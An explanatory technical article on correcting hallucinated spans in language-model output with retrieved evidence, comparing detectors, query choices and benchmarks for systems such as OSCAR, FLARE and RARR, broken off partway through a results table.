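# Correcting flagged spans of generated text with retrieved evidence, and why the original error can return

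## What it means to correct only the doubtful parts of a text

Language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is often right in most places and wrong in a few. One family of methods repairs such text by rewriting only the passages most likely to be wrong. A detector marks these passages, a search engine looks for relevant documents, and the model rewrites the passages with the documents in its input.

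These errors are usually called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods and mentions a common alternative definition, which is statements with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. A correction system needs a definition that draws on both, because it can usually compare a statement only with the documents it has found. Here, a hallucination is a statement in generated text that is false or that the available evidence does not support.

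Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from other facts. They argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training does not fix this, since most tests of language models give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know". That would explain why a draft can get its grammar and well-known facts right but give a wrong name or date where the training text contained little information about it.

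A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights alone. Retrieval supplements this knowledge with passages from a collection such as Wikipedia or from the open web. A search program called the retriever finds passages for a query, and the system adds them to the model's input as evidence. But *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier findings that models with retrieval sometimes ignore or contradict the retrieved documents.

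### How the two kinds of model write

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Its confidence at that position is the probability of the token it chose. For example, if "Pennsylvania" gets 0.5 and "Delaware" gets 0.3, and the model writes "Pennsylvania", its confidence is 0.5. The word can still be wrong when confidence is high. A span is a run of consecutive words.

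Most language models are left-to-right, or autoregressive, and *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) still describes them as the dominant kind. Such a model writes one token at a time. With a question *q* and evidence *D*, the probability of a response *x* of *L* tokens is

$$p(x \mid q, D) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, q, D).$$

Each factor depends on the question, the evidence and the tokens already written. Nothing to the right of position *i* enters into it.

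A masked diffusion language model works differently. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained one with eight billion parameters, called LLaDA, by hiding a random share of the tokens in each training text behind mask symbols and having the model predict them from the tokens left visible. To write, LLaDA starts from a response made entirely of masks. At every step it predicts all the masked tokens at once, keeps some of the predictions (commonly the most confident ones) and turns the others back into masks for the next step. At step *t* the model computes, for each masked position,

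$$p(x_i \mid x^t, q, D),$$

where $x^t$ is the whole partly filled response, on both sides of position *i*. With one token per word, and far fewer steps than a real model would take, the two ways of writing a sentence look like this:

```
Left-to-right model
step 1    Joe
step 2    Joe Biden
step 3    Joe Biden attended
...
step 11   Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania and graduated in 1965

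Masked diffusion model
start     ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ ___
step 1    Joe Biden ___ the University ___ ___ and ___ ___ ___
step 2    Joe Biden attended the University of ___ and graduated in ___
step 3    Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania and graduated in 1965
```

Now suppose that "Pennsylvania" needs to be replaced. With a diffusion model, the system can put a mask back in its place and run a few more steps. The model then predicts the missing word from "Joe Biden attended the University of" on the left and "and graduated in 1965" on the right, as it learned to do in training. Masking tokens that the model has already written is called remasking, and the surrounding text that stays unchanged is called the frozen context. The model can use the words on both sides because of a small difference in design. According to the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large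 Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), the diffusion model LLaDA has much the same architecture as an ordinary language model but omits the causal mask, which blocks information from later positions.

A left-to-right model cannot do this directly, because when it predicts the seventh word, its input does not include the eighth to eleventh. Editing systems get round this by copying the whole draft into the prompt and asking for a new version. But the model then writes the new version from the first word onward, and nothing in that process forces it to keep the words that were not in doubt.

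Diffusion models do not correct themselves by default, though. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard decoding never returns to a token once the model has committed to it, so correcting a token requires an added step that reopens it.

### The procedure in five steps

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania". The right answer is the University of Delaware. Voteview, a database on members of Congress, lists his graduation there in 1965 and his law degree from Syracuse in 1968 (*BIDEN, Joseph Robinette (Joe), Jr. (1942-)*). The example below shows the correction with a little more text around the error.

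1. Draft. The model writes: "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania and graduated in 1965. He entered the Senate in 1973." The university is wrong and both dates are right.

2. Flag. A detector marks the words that look doubtful, and "the University of Pennsylvania" becomes a flagged span, due for regeneration. The detector does not know the truth. It relies on signs such as low confidence or, with diffusion models, cross-chain entropy: the system has the model write several drafts, revealing the tokens in a different random order each time, and measures how much the drafts disagree at each position. The value is zero where every draft has the same token.

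3. Query. The system turns the flagged span into a search. Jiang and colleagues suggest a question, "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" Searching with the false sentence itself is riskier. Biden's son Beau, whose full name was also Joseph Robinette Biden, did take a degree at the University of Pennsylvania, so the search may well return a true passage about the wrong man.

4. Regenerate. With the Voteview biography as evidence in its input, the model writes the flagged span again. A diffusion model refills the masked words in place, while a left-to-right model rewrites the sentence. If all goes well, the new span reads "the University of Delaware".

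5. Accept or reject. A check decides whether the new wording replaces the old. It may ask whether the evidence supports the new claim, or whether the edit went further than it needed to. Gao and colleagues, for instance, reject any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the original text. The change from "Pennsylvania" to "Delaware" takes ten single-character edits and passes easily. Had it failed, the old span would have stayed.

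### Why regenerate a span and not the whole text

One reason to correct only the doubtful parts of a text is that it can save time. In the experiments in *OSCAR* (Shah, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), the system remasked about 18.7% of the tokens on average, and the whole procedure took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary generation. Most of the extra time went into producing eight drafts in parallel to find the doubtful spans; refilling those spans added only about a tenth of the time of an ordinary run. The saving depends on the kind of model. The editor in RARR rewrites the whole passage however small the change, so small edits need a different justification there.

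It rests on the sound content. Any sentence that a model writes afresh is a sentence it can get wrong, and a correct date or a well-judged phrase may not survive. Gao and colleagues therefore score a revision on two scales. Attribution is how much of the revised text the evidence supports; human judges decide this sentence by sentence, and the score is the share of sentences with full support. Preservation is how much of the original survives. It combines a judgement on whether the revision keeps the original intent with a count of changed characters:

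$$\text{preservation} = \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{character edits}}{\text{length of the original}},\ 0\right),$$

which drops to zero if the intent has changed. In the Biden draft, the biography supports one sentence of two before the correction and both after it, so attribution goes from 0.5 to 1. The draft has 103 characters and the correction makes ten edits, which leaves preservation at about 0.90. The second scale is there because the first is so easy to satisfy. As Gao and colleagues remark, an editor could reach perfect attribution by throwing the text away and pasting in any retrieved document, which of course supports itself. They add that attribution is no proof of truth either, since the source may be wrong.

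One of the two ways regeneration can fail is a repeated error, where the new span makes the same false claim as before. For example, a system might mask "Pennsylvania", search for evidence, and then fill the gap with "Pennsylvania" again. Such errors are not rare. Oh and colleagues took 77 failed solutions to small Sudoku puzzles, where every cell has one right digit, and had a diffusion model predict only the wrong cells again while the rest stayed fixed. This repaired 6 of the solutions. The model had no retrieved evidence, so the result shows how strongly the surrounding text can push a model towards an old mistake, but not how far good evidence would offset that effect.

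A broken answer is one that was right before correction and wrong after it. Suppose the draft had already contained the correct answer, "Delaware", but an oversensitive detector flagged it. The search retrieves the passage about Beau Biden, and the model uses it to replace "Delaware" with "Pennsylvania". A repeated error only wastes effort, but a broken answer makes the text worse, so a system that flags freely needs a stricter check at the end.

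### Systems that follow the procedure

Five systems build on these steps, and they differ most in when they search and how much they rewrite. RARR, by Gao and colleagues, takes finished text from any model, generates questions about it, searches the web for answers and has a left-to-right model edit the text where it conflicts with the search results. FLARE, by Jiang and colleagues, drafts one sentence at a time as it writes. If any token in the draft sentence has a low probability, FLARE searches and rewrites the sentence. OSCAR remasks the spans where a diffusion model's parallel drafts differ and refills them, using retrieved evidence where a collection is available.

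*Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* (Jünger, Lovelace and colleagues, 2026) introduces SARDI. While a diffusion model is still filling in its response, SARDI adds the tentative words to the search query and fetches new evidence before the model commits to them. *Mask-to-Correct+* (Santra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single claim and masks the parts most likely to need revision. A language model then corrects those parts with evidence from several retrievers, and the method takes a majority vote among the results.

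### Exact match and F1

Much of the evidence about these systems comes from question answering, where each question has a reference answer and a program can do the marking. Two scores are standard, and *SQuAD* (2016), a large collection of reading questions, defines both. Exact match is 1 if the answer is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. F1 measures the overlap in words. Before comparing, the program removes differences that do not matter: *BOS Summary* (2026), which spells out the usual recipe, puts everything in lower case and drops punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Precision *P* is then the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, recall *R* is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and

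$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

If the reference is "University of Delaware", the uncorrected answer, "University of Pennsylvania", shares two of its three words with the reference, so precision (*P*), recall (*R*) and F1 are all 2/3.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the University of Delaware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| University of Pennsylvania | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
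| Delaware | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |

The false answer gets a higher F1 than the short one that most people would accept. Exact match is too strict and gives "Delaware" a score of zero. Benchmarks partly offset this by listing several acceptable answers and counting the best match. Even so, human answers to the SQuAD questions reached only 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and most of the mismatches were due to inessential words. F1 is especially weak for work on hallucination, where the whole error may be one word in a long name.

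Both scores are averages over many questions, so they can rise even when the correction breaks some answers. Shah and colleagues report that LLaDA's exact match rose from 51.0% to 61.4% on 500 TriviaQA questions. The correction fixed 57 answers and broke 5, a net gain of 52.

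## Finding the spans to regenerate

A detector can find doubtful words by measuring the model's confidence in each word, checking whether several drafts of the same text disagree, or comparing the text with retrieved documents.

### Low confidence

FLARE (Jiang et al.) uses the simplest rule. It drafts one sentence at a time, and if any token has a probability below a threshold θ, it runs a search and rewrites the sentence. If "Pennsylvania" has a probability of 0.5, FLARE catches the error when θ is 0.6 but misses it when θ is 0.4. A second threshold, β, marks the low-probability words in the sentence, which FLARE uses to build its search query.

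Because one token below θ is enough to trigger a search, long sentences trigger searches more often than short ones. If every token had an independent 5% chance of falling below θ, a sentence of 10 tokens would trigger a search 40% of the time and a sentence of 30 tokens 79% of the time. Jiang and colleagues usually got good results when 40% to 80% of sentences triggered a search. On questions that combine facts from two Wikipedia articles, accuracy levelled off once more than 60% of sentences triggered a search. On yes-or-no questions about common sense, accuracy fell once more than 50% did, which they attribute to noise from unnecessary retrieval. A rule that works best when it flags about half of all sentences does little to identify which words are wrong.

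Using token probabilities to find errors also assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. But this probability concerns the next word, not the truth of the claim. The model splits probability among "Biden attended", "Biden studied at" and "Biden went to", so each can look doubtful although all three are fine. A widespread misconception, however, can get a high probability at every word.

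Oh and colleagues used Sudoku to measure how much error detection based on a model's confidence misses. They trained LLaDA on worked solutions and had it solve 190 four-by-four puzzles. They then trained a linear probe to tell wrong cells from right ones. The probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally at each position. They measured detection by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong cell is rated more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

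On the finished puzzles, the probe reached 0.838 and confidence reached 0.685. When the model first filled a cell, the figures were 0.866 and 0.732. The model's internal states therefore carried information about the error that its stated probabilities did not. The probe also ranked the wrong cells of a puzzle above the right ones in the same puzzle, so it was doing more than recognising hard puzzles. But it needs labelled examples, which are much harder to get for prose than for Sudoku. Locating the errors rarely made it possible to repair them in place.

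A diffusion model offers more to measure because it computes probabilities for every position at every step. *TRE* (Weng, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the entropy of these probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Wrong answers differed most from right ones in the entropy of the tokens that the model was revealing at each step, especially in the last steps. *DynHD* (Qian, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a detector that ignores the padding in a fixed-length response, tracks the entropy of the remaining tokens from step to step, and compares the resulting curve with the one predicted for a factual answer to that question. Both methods produce a single score for the whole answer, which a system can use to decide whether the answer needs work, but the system still has to find the words to mask.

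### Disagreement between drafts

OSCAR looks for those words by comparing drafts. When a diffusion model fills in a wrong word early, it tends to choose later words that fit the mistake. If it fills the positions in another order, a different word may come first and the mistake may never arise. Shah and colleagues therefore compare eight drafts with different random orders, which they call chains. If $\hat p_i(v)$ is the share of chains that end with token *v* at position *i*, the cross-chain entropy there is

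$$H_i = -\sum_v \hat p_i(v)\,\ln \hat p_i(v).$$

Suppose that five of the eight chains write "Pennsylvania" and three write "Delaware". Then

$$H_i = -\left(\tfrac{5}{8}\ln\tfrac{5}{8} + \tfrac{3}{8}\ln\tfrac{3}{8}\right) \approx 0.29 + 0.37 = 0.66 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Other splits give these values:

| Tokens at one position in eight drafts | Cross-chain entropy (nats) |
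| --- | --- |
| all the same | 0 |
| seven against one | 0.38 |
| five against three | 0.66 |
| four against four | 0.69 |
| all different | 2.08 |

The entropy doesn't depend on the model's confidence. It would still be 0.66 if the model had assigned a probability of 0.9 to the choice in each chain.

OSCAR turns the values into flagged spans as follows:

1. It ranks the positions in the text and keeps those above the 80th percentile, which is at most the top 20%.
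2. It joins neighbouring positions into spans.
3. It widens each span by two tokens on either side and discards spans shorter than three tokens.
4. It chooses the draft to correct, which is the one whose tokens agree best with the other drafts.

In the third step, the system seems to discard short spans before it widens the rest, although Shah and colleagues mention the widening first. If widening came first, a single flagged token would grow to five, and the minimum length would hardly ever apply. But raising the minimum from three tokens to five lowered F1 by 1.1 points.

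In the Biden draft, the order of widening and discarding determines whether the error gets repaired. Suppose "Pennsylvania" is one token and the only point of disagreement. If OSCAR widens spans first, it masks "University of Pennsylvania and graduated". If it discards short spans first, it drops this one, and the wrong university stays in the chosen draft, which agrees with the majority. A wrong year or surname can also be short enough to be discarded.

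### How well disagreement locates errors

Testing a detector of this kind requires texts in which someone has marked the wrong words. The usual source is *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 responses from six language models. The models answered questions, summarised news and described businesses from supplied documents, and human annotators marked every span that the documents contradicted or did not support.

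Shah and colleagues report that on RAGTruth, with LLaDA generating the text, the most disputed 20% of positions contained 67.3% of the hallucinated ones, compared with an expected 20% for a random choice. The top 10% contained 48.2%. The figures for TraceDet, a trained detector for diffusion models, were 47.8% and 31.5%. But TraceDet combines the uncertainty of all tokens to judge the whole answer, so using it to rank single positions requires some adaptation, and it may be a weak baseline for this task.

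These percentages do not show how much sound text gets flagged along with the errors. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) finds that 3% to 4% of the words in RAGTruth's test answers are hallucinated, depending on the task. At 4%, a 1,000-word text has 40 hallucinated words. If OSCAR flags 200 words and catches 67.3% of those 40, it has flagged 27 hallucinated words and 173 sound ones. LLaDA may well make more mistakes than the models in RAGTruth, but even if 10% of its words were hallucinated, two thirds of the flagged words would be sound.

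A more basic problem with the 67.3% is that RAGTruth's labels apply to answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2, not from LLaDA or Dream, the two diffusion models in the OSCAR experiments. Cross-chain entropy exists only for text that the diffusion model writes itself, and a label on the fortieth word of GPT-4's answer cannot be used to grade the fortieth word of LLaDA's. Shah and colleagues state only that RAGTruth's span annotations supply the ground truth.

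People may have annotated LLaDA's answers afresh. *ReDeEP* (2024) needed labels for Llama 3, another model missing from the collection, and describes how three annotators judged that model's answers by hand. *LUMINA* (2025) also uses a separately annotated set for Llama 3. An easier method would be to search LLaDA's answers for phrases that annotators had marked in other models' answers, but this would miss any mistake that only LLaDA made. A program could also label the answers by checking them against the documents, but then the 67.3% would partly measure agreement between two detectors. Until it is clear which labels were used, the figure is weak evidence of how precisely OSCAR finds errors.

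Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided the problem by testing each model only on the RAGTruth answers it had written itself. Their detector, which uses features of the model's internal states, reached an AUROC of 0.84 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.90 for the 13-billion-parameter version. OSCAR's AUROC on RAGTruth is only 0.639. The sparse-autoencoder detector classifies whole answers and can then trace each classification back to particular tokens.

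OSCAR does better on short answers to questions. Averaged over three question sets with LLaDA, its AUROC is 86.5%, against 84.2% for DynHD. Shah and colleagues got this result by having GPT-4o judge whether each answer was right in substance. With exact match, OSCAR's AUROC is 76.4%. The marking method matters because it determines which answers count as errors. If all the drafts agree on "Delaware" and the reference is "University of Delaware", exact match counts a correct answer as a hallucination that the detector missed.

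The OSCAR paper contradicts itself about how DynHD's answers were marked, so it is unclear whether OSCAR leads. According to one note to its results, the trained detectors were scored by exact match only, but according to another, they were scored by the LLM judge. If exact match is right, OSCAR trails by 7.8 points when both are scored that way; if the judge is right, it leads by 2.3. DynHD's scores for LLaDA are also within 0.1 of those that Qian and colleagues published, so they look copied from there rather than measured on the same drafts. Even the comparison that favours OSCAR is close. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require two facts, the 95% interval for OSCAR's judged score runs from 83.2 to 89.9, which includes DynHD's 84.2.

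The random reveal orders seem to help. Shah and colleagues also adapted SelfCheckGPT, an older method that compares separately sampled answers, to the diffusion model. With the same number of drafts, it averaged 57.7, compared with OSCAR's 76.4 under exact match.

It is less clear how early a system could stop and check. Shah and colleagues found that hallucinated and sound positions in factual answers diverge early in generation and stay apart. Weng and colleagues found little difference between right and wrong answers until near the end, but they measured the uncertainty of a single run. Both findings can hold, because the drafts may already disagree while each run still looks normal. An early check would then need several drafts.

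### Errors that disagreement misses, and false alarms

If all eight chains write "Pennsylvania", the entropy is zero and OSCAR sees nothing wrong. Shah and colleagues counted such cases:

| Dataset | Hallucinations | All chains agree | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 245 | 38 | 15.5% |
| HotpotQA | 315 | 63 | 20.0% |
| RAGTruth | 592 | 53 | 9.0% |

The paper describes these as shares of hallucinated positions, but the totals fit whole answers better. LLaDA's exact match before correction was 51.0% on TriviaQA and 37.0% on HotpotQA. With 500 questions each, that leaves 245 and 315 wrong answers, exactly the totals in the table. The RAGTruth total, 592, is likewise 33.1% of 1,788 answers, the share the paper reports as hallucinated. So the 9% to 20% is probably the share of wrong answers in which the drafts showed no disagreement.

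On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the chains agreed on the one-token answers and OSCAR changed none of them. It therefore missed all 73 of LLaDA's wrong answers out of 500 (14.6%), though Shah and colleagues, who included the test as a control, present the lack of changes as proper restraint. Generating more drafts will not reveal an error if the model has learned a false fact, or has no relevant knowledge and always makes the same guess.

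One likely cause of false alarms is harmless rewording, because cross-chain entropy compares tokens regardless of their meaning. If some drafts say that Biden "attended" the university and others say that he "studied at" it, the entropy is positive even though the drafts agree on the fact.

The other is a shift in position. Here are two drafts that agree on everything:

```
position   1     2      3         4         5           6           7         8
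draft A    Joe   Biden  attended  the       University  of          Delaware
draft B    Joe   Biden  Jr.       attended  the         University  of        Delaware
```

One extra word misaligns the drafts, and from the third position on they never match. If four drafts follow A and four follow B, each of these positions has an entropy of at least 0.69 nats while both versions continue. That is slightly more than the 0.66 nats for the factual disagreement between Pennsylvania and Delaware. In a longer text, these harmless mismatches would rank above the actual error.

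Token counts in the OSCAR paper suggest that drafts often disagree because of differences in wording or alignment rather than facts. Eight drafts contain an average of 2.7 different tokens per position, but the median is one. At least half of the positions therefore show no disagreement, and the others must average more than four different tokens. A disagreement over one fact would usually produce only two or three. Aligning the drafts before comparing them, as programs do when they show the changes between two versions of a document, should remove some of these false alarms.

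The fixed cut-off adds to the problem because it depends on the ranking within one text. OSCAR can flag a fifth of a text that has no errors, if the wording varies enough, but never more than a fifth of a text that is mostly wrong. Shah and colleagues tried other settings and measured the F1 of the corrected answers, averaged over the three question sets. The average F1 without correction was 62.9.

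| Share of positions flagged | F1 after correction |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 64.1 |
| 10% | 66.5 |
| 15% | 68.2 |
| 20% | 69.0 |
| 25% | 68.1 |
| 30% | 66.8 |
| 40% | 63.7 |

Flagging too little text leaves errors in place, while flagging too much risks changing correct words. Any share from 15% to 25% works about equally well, but at 40% most of the benefit is gone. These results come mostly from short answers, so the best share for a long report with few errors may be much lower.

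### Detectors that read the evidence

One kind of detector takes the question, the retrieved passages and the answer, and returns the spans of the answer that the passages do not support. It can catch a mistake that appears in every draft, because its output need not depend on how uncertain the model that wrote the answer was.

The standard score is again F1, computed over the characters that the detector and the human annotators marked. If the annotators marked "the University of Pennsylvania" (30 characters) and the detector marked only "Pennsylvania" (12), precision is 1, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.57, even though the detector found the error.

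Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared several detectors on RAGTruth in this way in *SOPO*. Their own detector has four billion parameters and is trained by reinforcement learning, with span-level F1 as the reward. When it gets an example wrong in training, a larger model comments on its reasoning and asks a guiding question without revealing the answer. LettuceDetect is a smaller classifier that labels each token as supported or not. GPT-5 and o3 are general models, since superseded, that worked from instructions alone.

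| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOPO-4B | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 |
| LettuceDetect-Large | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 |
| o3 | 43.8 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5 | 30.7 | 71.1 | 42.9 |

Niu and colleagues' best detector scored 52.7 in 2024, so progress has been moderate. The general models find more of the errors but mark far too much text, and over two thirds of the characters GPT-5 marked were in sound text. GPT-5's recall is close to the 67.3% that OSCAR's top fifth achieves, and its precision is about twice the roughly 13% estimated for OSCAR above. This comparison is rough because the two methods were run on different texts.

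Trained detectors lose much of their lead on unfamiliar material. Huang and Lane tested seven detectors on 6,461 texts from six tasks. LettuceDetect scored 0.83 on RAGTruth's question answering, a task it was trained on, and 0.20 on biographies. GPT-5-mini, prompted with reasoning on, scored between 0.40 and 0.60 on every task. Huang and Lane report higher RAGTruth scores than Dong and colleagues do for the same detector, apparently because they average over answers and give credit for leaving a clean answer unmarked.

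Many of the remaining errors are misplaced span boundaries. GPT-5-mini's spans overlapped 74.9% of those annotators had marked, but they were on average 23 words too long when it marked too much and 31 words too short when it marked too little. If a span is too long, the system also regenerates correct text and may introduce errors into it. A span that is too short leaves part of the false claim in the context that the system keeps unchanged.

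The labels are imperfect. RAGTruth's annotators agreed on 78.8% of spans. Huang and Lane used GPT-5.4 to review the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini had missed entirely, and it classified 64% of the misses as labeling mistakes. RAGTruth also counts a detail as hallucinated if it is true but absent from the documents, so a system that follows these labels will sometimes rewrite a correct statement.

One way to get tighter spans is to check small facts one at a time. Rykov, Ionov and colleagues (2026), in *ENOKI*, give the example "Enoki is a mushroom cultivated in northern China", where the source mentions only China. Their system splits the sentence into increasingly specific facts: enoki is a mushroom, it is cultivated in China, it is cultivated in northern China. The source supports the first two but not the last, which adds only "northern", so the system marks only that word.

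The method scored 71.2 on PsiloQA and 52.1 on Mu-SHROOM, two other collections of labelled answers, beating every rival tested. On RAGTruth it scored 37.3, below the 42.2 of a detector trained on that collection. These scores count matching spans rather than characters. The method can only check the facts it extracts, so it doesn't check anything the splitting step leaves out.

Other recent detectors measure how much a word depends on the evidence. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly the retrieved documents influenced each token, including indirectly through earlier tokens, and then smooths these estimates into continuous spans. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) describes a detector that masks a span of the answer, tries to predict it from the source text, and marks it as unsupported if confidence in the prediction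 is low. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) extends span detection to program code and the output of software tools, where one invented method name can break an otherwise correct answer.

All these detectors need the documents before they can flag anything, which changes the order of the five steps. If the system has already retrieved passages for the original question, the detector can use those. Otherwise the system has to search for evidence on every claim, doubtful or not, as RARR does when it generates questions about a finished text. The detector's accuracy also depends on the quality of the passages, and the one about Beau Biden would mislead a detector too.

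## Using the flagged text as the search query

The flagged text contains the claim in doubt, so it is the obvious search query, but any false words in it can make the search return the wrong evidence. Systems therefore differ in how much of the text they include in the query.

### Four queries for one error

Take the Biden draft again, and suppose that the user had asked where he studied before he entered the Senate. These are four ways to search for evidence about the university:

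| Method | Query |
| --- | --- |
| Raw span (OSCAR) | the University of Pennsylvania |
| Masked sentence (FLARE) | Joe Biden attended the University of ___ and graduated in 1965. |
| Generated question (FLARE) | Which university did Joe Biden attend? |
| User's question plus draft (SARDI) | Where did Joe Biden study before he entered the Senate? Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania and graduated in 1965. He entered the Senate in 1973. |

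OSCAR searches with the uncertain span and keeps a single passage of 256 tokens. Shah and colleagues found that searching with the span gave an F1 1.8 points higher than searching with the full question. Since OSCAR widens its spans, the actual query may be closer to "Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania and graduated". The surname is included only because it is two words away. If the sentence had begun with "He", or if a few more words had separated Biden from the university, the query would not contain his name.

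FLARE searches with either a masked sentence or a generated question. To mask the sentence, it deletes the tokens whose probability falls below β and searches with the rest. To generate a question, it gives a second language model the user's request, the text so far and the doubtful phrase, and prompts it to write a question that the phrase answers. A sentence with several doubtful phrases produces several questions, and FLARE interleaves their search results into one list.

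SARDI joins the user's question to everything the model has tentatively written, including the doubtful words.

### How false words mislead a search

FLARE and SARDI mostly use BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. For a query *s* and a passage *d* it has the form

$$\text{score}(d, s) = \sum_{w \in s} \text{weight}(w, d),$$

where the weight is zero if the passage lacks the word *w*, and is larger for rare words. Adding a false word to the query therefore does not lower the score of the right passage. It raises the scores of all the passages that contain the false word, and some of them may overtake the right one.

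A simplified version shows how this works for Biden. Suppose the collection has three passages:

- A: "Joe Biden graduated from the University of Delaware in 1965."
- B: "Beau Biden, a son of Joe Biden, graduated from the University of Pennsylvania."
- C: "The University of Pennsylvania is a private university in Philadelphia."

Give a passage one point for each word of the query that it contains, counting a word twice if the query has it twice and ignoring small words such as "the" and "of":

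| Query | A: Joe | B: Beau | C: the university |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw span | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Raw span, widened by two words | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Whole sentence | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Masked sentence | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Generated question | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| User's question plus draft | 7 | 7 | 2 |

Searching with the raw span ranks the right passage last. Widening the span adds the name Biden, but the passage about Beau then ranks first because it matches both the surname and the false university. Only the masked sentence ranks the right passage first. The user's question ranks both Biden passages well above the one about the university, but it doesn't distinguish the father from the son, so a system using it would have to keep more than one passage to be sure of including the right one.

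If the model mixes up the two men when it reads passage B, it will repeat the error, now with a source that seems to confirm it. The damage from passage C is less obvious. It contains nothing about where Biden studied, but it repeats the false name and takes the place of a passage that could have corrected the error.

Real retrievers are better than this word count. Contriever, which OSCAR uses, compares passages by meaning. But no retriever can recover a subject that the query leaves out. *InfiniSearch* (2026) presents a search system for very large text collections. For a claim about anxiety, the system used the associated term "cognitive disruption" as a separate query and fetched a document about concussions. That document ranked only twentieth, and the top result for most claims was highly relevant, but the system also had other queries, while OSCAR has only the span.

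### How often a wrong guess spoils the search

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how a wrong guess affects search agents, models that write their own queries and choose which results to open. They invented small worlds, each described in 19 to 29 short documents, so no model could know the answers from training. One question was who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". In some trials, the user also suggested a wrong name and asked the agent to check it.

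The wrong name reduced the share of trials in which any search returned evidence for the right answer by 55.5 percentage points with GPT-5.6 Luna and 41.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy fell by 43.5 and 42.0 points, respectively. The share of trials with such evidence fell by 9.5 points with Qwen3-Next and by at most half a point with each of the other six models in the comparison.

Luna's queries repeated the wrong name more often, and because the search tool matched words, the results favoured documents containing that name. Xiao and Yu could not tell whether the model was looking for confirmation or just copying the name. A system that uses the flagged span as its query copies the name every time, so the difference hardly matters there.

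In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) found no such loss on a larger collection. They gave two agents 100 hard questions and about 100,000 documents to search. In some runs, the conversation already contained a wrong answer, usually one the model had given earlier without searching. With the wrong answer present, the share of answer-bearing documents that the agents found rose from 50.4% to 51.4% for Qwen3.5 and from 24.6% to 31.4% for Nemotron.

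These agents searched about 15 and 9 times per question with a retriever that compares meanings, so one bad query did little harm. OSCAR searches once per span and keeps one passage, so it depends more on a single query. The results of Pagadala and colleagues are therefore weak evidence that OSCAR can tolerate a bad one.

One remedy is to search for facts that distinguish the possible answers. In *HYPER*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models choose a provisional answer to a multiple-choice medical question and then write three queries, one for evidence supporting that answer, one for facts that separate the leading options, and one for the meaning of key details in the question. When the provisional answer was wrong, the final answer repeated it in 41.3% of cases. The model did not see the provisional answer when it wrote the final one, but because the same model produced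 both, some of these repeats probably come from the model's existing tendency to choose that answer rather than from the search results.

The supporting query helped even when the provisional answer was wrong. Removing its passages lowered accuracy in those cases from 39.8% to 37.9%. Removing the separating query's passages lowered it more, to 36.6%, and made repeats more common. Each removal also left the model with less text, which may explain part of the loss.

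For the Biden example, a separating query would be "Did Joe Biden graduate from the University of Pennsylvania or the University of Delaware?" Writing that query requires a second candidate, which a single draft doesn't provide. OSCAR's drafts often would provide one, because when they disagree about the university, both names are available before the search begins. OSCAR doesn't use its drafts this way, and Chang and colleagues tested the idea only on questions that came with a list of options.

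### What FLARE's comparison of queries found

In 2023, Jiang and colleagues compared search queries using text-davinci-003, a long-superseded GPT-3.5 model. Their main test used 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset of questions that combine facts from Wikipedia articles, such as "Why did the founder of Versus die?" They gave the model two retrieved passages at a time.

| Query | Exact match |
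| --- | --- |
| The previous sentence | 39.0 |
| The whole tentative next sentence | 48.8 |
| The next sentence, masked below 0.2 | 49.8 |
| The next sentence, masked below 0.4 | 51.0 |
| The next sentence, masked below 0.6 | 50.6 |

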